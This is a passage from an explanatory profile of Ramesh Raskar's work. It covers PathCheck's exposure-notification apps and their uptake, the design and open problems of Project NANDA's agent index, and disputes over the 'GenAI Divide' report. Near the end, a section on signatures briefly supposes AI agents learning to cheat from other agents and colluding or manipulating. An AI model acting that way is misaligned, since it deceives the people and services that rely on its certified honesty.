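The server holds random keys and has no record of who met whom. Each phone makes the comparison itself, as in the plan for Safe Paths, but it compares random numbers instead of places. Google and Apple did not necessarily take the design from Raskar, since several other groups had worked on decentralized Bluetooth systems, including a separate MIT project called PACT.

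Google and Apple allowed only governments and government-approved developers to use their exposure notification system. The PathCheck Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of Safe Paths, adopted it and supplied software for apps in Hawaii, Minnesota, Louisiana and Guam. In July 2020 Raskar testified about exposure notification before the House of Representatives' task force on artificial intelligence.

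PathCheck can reasonably claim to have released the first exposure notification system in the United States that used GPS, but broader claims to be first are incorrect. Singapore deployed a national app in March 2020. In the United States, the University of Alabama at Birmingham began piloting the first app to use Google and Apple's system that August, and Virginia launched the first statewide one two days later.

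### Uptake and results

By June 2021, 26 of the 56 US states and territories (counting the District of Columbia) had launched an app, all using Google and Apple's system. Uptake reported by the states that May ranged from 1.2 percent in Arizona to 45.7 percent in Hawaii. A warning requires the system on both phones, so if people mixed at random, it would cover about 21 percent of encounters in Hawaii (0.457 squared) but only about one in 7,000 in Arizona.

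Much of the credit for Hawaii's figure may belong to Google and Apple rather than PathCheck. In September 2020 the companies introduced Exposure Notifications Express, a ready-made version that spared states the work of building an app. iPhone users only had to switch it on in their settings. Every state that offered Express, alone or alongside its own app, had higher uptake than any state with only a custom app. In Nevada, uptake among adults had been stuck at 5 percent for months and rose to 9 percent within four days of the launch of Express. Google and Apple told GAO that adoption quadrupled in four states that added Express, though GAO cautioned that other factors may have contributed.

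Hawaii, Minnesota and Louisiana all added Express to their custom apps in the first months of 2021, before the states reported those figures, while Arizona had only a custom app. It is hard to tell how many of Hawaii's users came through PathCheck's app, how many through Express, and how many because of the state's publicity. GAO also pointed out that downloads are a poor measure of use, since some people never use an app they download and others download it more than once.

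PathCheck did offer help to health departments that lacked the staff to build anything themselves. Officials in all nine states that GAO interviewed said they had limited technical expertise and needed outside support. Reported development costs reached $700,000, but one state paid nothing because a nonprofit had built its app.

It is harder to establish whether the apps slowed the pandemic, partly because of the privacy protections that Raskar and others had argued for. The health authority doesn't know who received a warning, so it can't easily check whether those people took a test or stayed at home. There is also no straightforward way to find out what share of infected users uploaded their keys. A centralized system, such as Singapore's, gives officials more data to study, but it also exposes more sensitive information to them and to anyone who breaks into the server.

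Researchers estimated that Washington State's service prevented about 5,500 cases in its first four months, or roughly 72 per 100,000 residents. In the United Kingdom, they estimated that each additional percentage point of uptake reduced infections by 2.3 percent. These estimates support exposure notification as a method, but neither figure measures PathCheck's work, because Washington used Express and Britain had its own national app.

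## Project NANDA and his case for decentralized AI

Split learning and PathCheck each left one kind of data with its owners. Raskar went on to lead MIT's Decentralized AI Program, which applied the same principle to AI in general. Its six working groups covered agents, small devices, privacy, markets for knowledge, simulations of large populations, and infrastructure. Companies paid for different levels of membership. Diamond members could join five groups and the steering board, while Gold members could join one.

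Raskar soon focused mainly on AI agents. In 2025 he co-founded Project NANDA with Gunjan Sinha, according to the conference page for Raskar and Gorskikh's *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (2026). NANDA stands for Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture, and the project aims to build open infrastructure that lets agents run by different organizations find and interact with one another.

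Maria Gorskikh, a core contributor to the project, defines an AI agent as "a model that uses tools in a loop." *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, a July 2026 MIT Sloan article by Walsh, includes an example from Raskar. A 70-year-old woman in rural India who has pre-diabetes wants to attend a festival in a nearby city. Her agent buys the train ticket, negotiates a price with a hotel near a clinic and arranges suitable meals. To do this, it must find the railway's and hotel's agents and have some reason to trust them.

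Corporate sponsors support the work at MIT. According to MIT Media Lab's *Nanda*, each pays $50,000 per research theme and must already belong to the lab's consortium. Sponsors may suggest research questions and publish a white paper with the team. NANDA is also the flagship project of the Foundation for Agentic Networks, led by Chris Pease, its president and chief executive. In an event announcement, NANDA offered early partners "preferential access to emerging standards," which is in tension with the project's aim of keeping those standards open to everyone.

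### One lookup in the NANDA Index

Browsers find websites through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into a server's address. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argued that DNS would not suit AI agents, which might number in the trillions and change servers every few seconds. DNS changes take minutes or hours to spread, and the certificates that browsers check prove only who owns a domain, not how an agent there behaves.

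Their alternative is the NANDA Index, a directory that holds very little. Suppose that a program, the requester, is looking for a translation agent that Salesforce runs, which is the example in the paper:

1. The requester sends the agent's name to the index.
2. The index returns a signed record of at most 120 bytes, called an AgentAddr. It contains an identifier, links to further information and an expiry time, which is one hour in the example. The signature allows the requester to detect tampering, so it can safely keep a copy until then.
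3. The requester follows a link to the agent's AgentFacts, a longer signed record of who the agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. One link leads to the operator's own website. A second, optional link leads to a copy held by a third party, so that the operator doesn't learn who is asking.
4. The requester checks the signatures on the AgentFacts and decides whether it trusts whoever issued them.
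5. It reads the agent's current address from the AgentFacts and connects. A stable address is good for one to six hours and a rotating one for 5 to 15 minutes.

The changing details stay out of the index because every change there would require a write to a shared system. An agent that moved every five minutes would need 288 new entries a day. With the address in AgentFacts, the operator updates its own file and the index entry stays the same. A company can list each of its agents separately or list only a link to its private registry, which then handles the rest of the lookup. Raskar and his co-authors call the result a "quilt."

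AgentFacts can carry credentials, which are signed statements from a party such as an auditor that the agent can do what its operator claims. An issuer that loses confidence in an agent adds the credential to a revocation list, which requesters check when they deal with the agent. Credentials can also expire in under five minutes. According to the paper, revocation takes less than a second, but that depends on the requester checking the list every time. A requester that relied on expiry alone could go on trusting a revoked credential for almost five minutes. Two of the lookup routes in the paper skip AgentFacts and go from the index to the agent, or to a service that picks an address for it, so a requester using either would never see the credentials.

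### Targets, costs and unfinished parts

Raskar and colleagues describe five properties of the design as "concrete guarantees," but they report no measurements of any of them. The figures are targets, and they list a cost beside each:

| Part of the design | Target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small index records | 10,000 times fewer writes than DNS | Little information to search by |
| Changing addresses | Switching to a working server in under a second | Stored copies go out of date quickly |
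| Private lookups | Nobody can link a query to the requester | 30 to 60 milliseconds of extra delay |
| Signed claims | Requesters can check them offline | Bulky records |
| Links to company registries | Companies keep control of their agents | Poorer information about tightly controlled agents |

They rate changing addresses and private lookups as only partly specified. The 120-byte size limit also looks doubtful. In the paper's sample index record, the three web addresses alone take up 158 characters, and a signature of the specified type adds another 64 bytes. Shorter addresses or compression might bring the record under the limit.

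Many questions remain open, including who should host AgentFacts, who sets the expiry times, whether outsiders may search the whole index, what happens when a routing service fails, and who pays. Formal rules for revocation appear under future work, although sub-second revocation is one of the five guarantees.

Fast lookups are a realistic goal. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports tests of a different agent directory, in which lookups took 25 milliseconds on average and 99 percent finished within 165 milliseconds. The prototype handled more than 29,000 queries a second. Those results don't show how NANDA would perform, and answering a query quickly is easier than updating every stored copy around the world within a second.

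### Message boxes, Host39 and NandaTown

By 2026 the project had added several parts. In their talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Raskar and Gorskikh described a message box that sits between an agent and the outside world. It checks who is sending a message, filters out spam and holds the rest until the agent is ready. Another part, Host39, is a website for people and small businesses that don't own an internet domain. They fill in a form and receive a hosted page describing their agent, which they can publish to the index.

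The index has become less ambitious. *Beyond DNS* introduced its own record formats, but *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* describes a later version that reuses an existing format, AI Catalog. This version identifies the directory a requester should consult and leaves the lookup to that directory. The change makes adoption easier because companies can keep the systems they have. The mechanisms for identity, trust and cooperation between directories, which most distinguished NANDA from an ordinary directory, still have no formal specification.

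NandaTown is a simulator for trying out such mechanisms before anyone depends on them. It divides the web of agents into 12 parts, including identity, registry, trust and payments. A developer can replace one part, run a marketplace, an auction or a vote, and see what breaks. The agents can be simple scripts or real AI models. By default, messages arrive instantly, so the simulated timings don't indicate speed on a real network. *NEST*, apparently the software behind NandaTown, is a simulator with the same 12 parts. Its default privacy layer does nothing, and its default reputation system has no defense against someone who creates many false identities. Its developers advise users to treat a passed test as a sign that nothing has broken, not as proof that a protocol works.

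There is little evidence of real use. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes an index that has a website for browsing agents and supports signing in through Google. In May 2026, the most popular of Project NANDA's 13 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub had 122 stars (user bookmarks). Agent Status, a monitoring company, planned a pilot with 10 to 20 agents listed through NANDA and Host39. There is more evidence of community interest. NANDA (2026) announced a July summit and hackathon at MIT with the Indian technology company HCLTech, and in August the project reported that groups in India, Boston and Milan were working on agents for public services.

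### Nine paths out of ten

Raskar supports his case with two comparisons from the history of computing. "Right now, we are in the mainframe era of AI," he said in the talk that Walsh reported, meaning that a few organizations own the large data centers that run AI. As computing gets cheaper, he expects a personal-computer era in which everybody has an agent, or five or ten. He says every city, car and refrigerator will have one too, though he doesn't know whether this will take two years or ten.

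Raskar also compares today's agent stores to AOL, the online service that many Americans used in the 1990s. AOL's customers were confined to the company's own directory until the open web let anyone create a site that any browser could visit. He argues that an agent from one company should likewise be able to find another company's agent, hand it work and pay it without anybody's permission.

Most companies build "agents for X," such as agents for booking travel. Raskar thinks the larger business opportunity is "X for agents," the services that agents will need: identity checks, reputations, insurance, repair, legal help and very small payments. NANDA would supply some of these, so he is also describing the market for his own project.

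He is not confident that the open version will win. He told the Sloan audience that "nine out of 10 paths" would probably lead to agents under corporate control. This fits poorly with the mainframe comparison, in which cheaper hardware seems to bring decentralization by itself. His complaint that Microsoft's PowerPoint and Apple's Keynote are incompatible suggests how the two views could be reconciled, since both programs are products of the personal-computer era. Cheap computing may let people own an agent while a few companies still decide which other agents it can interact with.

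The large AI companies have opened some of the technology. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral organization that hosts projects including the Model Context Protocol, the standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Its leading members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This only partly weakens the comparison with AOL, because a company can support an open protocol and still control which agents appear in its own store.

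Raskar doesn't discuss AI regulation or the danger that people might lose control of AI in either the Sloan article or the World's Fair talk, but he does expect agents to make mistakes and get sued. One of the two research themes offered to sponsors at the Media Lab also includes the risks of collusion, manipulation and gaps in accountability among agents.

### What a signature cannot prove

A signature on an AgentFacts record shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent will behave well. To address this, NANDA's design has outside auditors sign claims about an agent's abilities and lets each requester choose which auditors to believe. A cautious requester could insist on two independent audits. But the design doesn't require the certifier to be independent of the operator. In the sample AgentFacts record, Salesforce both runs the translation agent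 and certifies it for a full year.

A harder problem is that even an honest audit might miss how an agent will behave among other agents if the auditor examines it by itself. If agents copied cheating from those they dealt with, an agent correctly certified as honest could be cheating a day later.

Revoking an agent's credentials would help once somebody noticed the trouble, and signed identities would make it easier than on an anonymous network to establish which agent started it. But revocation would not stop other agents that had already copied it. NandaTown would be well suited to studying this. *NEST* already includes a test with 16 honest agents, four cheats and an observer, but the agents follow scripts, so the honest ones can't learn to cheat. Its version with real AI models is meant for 10 to 100 agents.

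A registry run by a single company has the advantage that its operator can remove an agent from search results for everyone at once. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system on Amazon's AgentCore service in which searches return only agents approved for publication, and an agent disappears from the results once the operator marks it as deprecated. NANDA deliberately gives no single company that power, so a careless requester may go on using an agent that more careful ones have rejected. Company registries wouldn't stop cheating from spreading between agents either. They would only make it quicker to remove an agent after someone catches it cheating.

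### "The GenAI Divide"

Far more people have probably heard of NANDA through a business report than through its index. "The GenAI Divide," published in the summer of 2025, became famous for the statement that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Raskar wrote it with Aditya Challapally, Pradyumna Chari and Chris Pease, the head of the Foundation for Agentic Networks. Challapally discussed the findings with Fortune (2025), whose article made them widely known.

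The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) traced the figure to a chart in the report. Of the organizations in the study, 60 percent had looked into custom AI tools, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into successful use. The "failing" 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. To count as a success, a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even counted as a failure. The figure also left out ordinary chatbots, which staff at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used for work.

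Fortune reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but the report itself lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5 percent comes from the interviews alone, as Wiblin believes, it represents two or three companies, and three successes in 52 are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 16 percent. Wiblin's corrected figure of a quarter is no more certain, because 20 percent of 52 is only about ten companies.

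Critics also objected to the conclusions. The report attributed the failures largely to tools that could not remember or learn, and recommended agent systems as the remedy, including NANDA. All four authors were working on such systems, and Wiblin found no disclosure of this as a conflict of interest. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticized the thin sourcing and raised the possibility that the report was guerrilla marketing. The conflict doesn't by itself make the numbers wrong, but the best-known version of the claim is wrong because of the mistake about pilots, which Wiblin says appears in the report as well as in the press.

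By then the figure had affected the stock market. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) described traders treating it as a verdict on AI as a whole, a conclusion the research did not support. One critic later sent Raskar and Chari written questions about their methods, but neither replied. Tod Machover, the Media Lab's faculty director, did reply, calling the report "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece."
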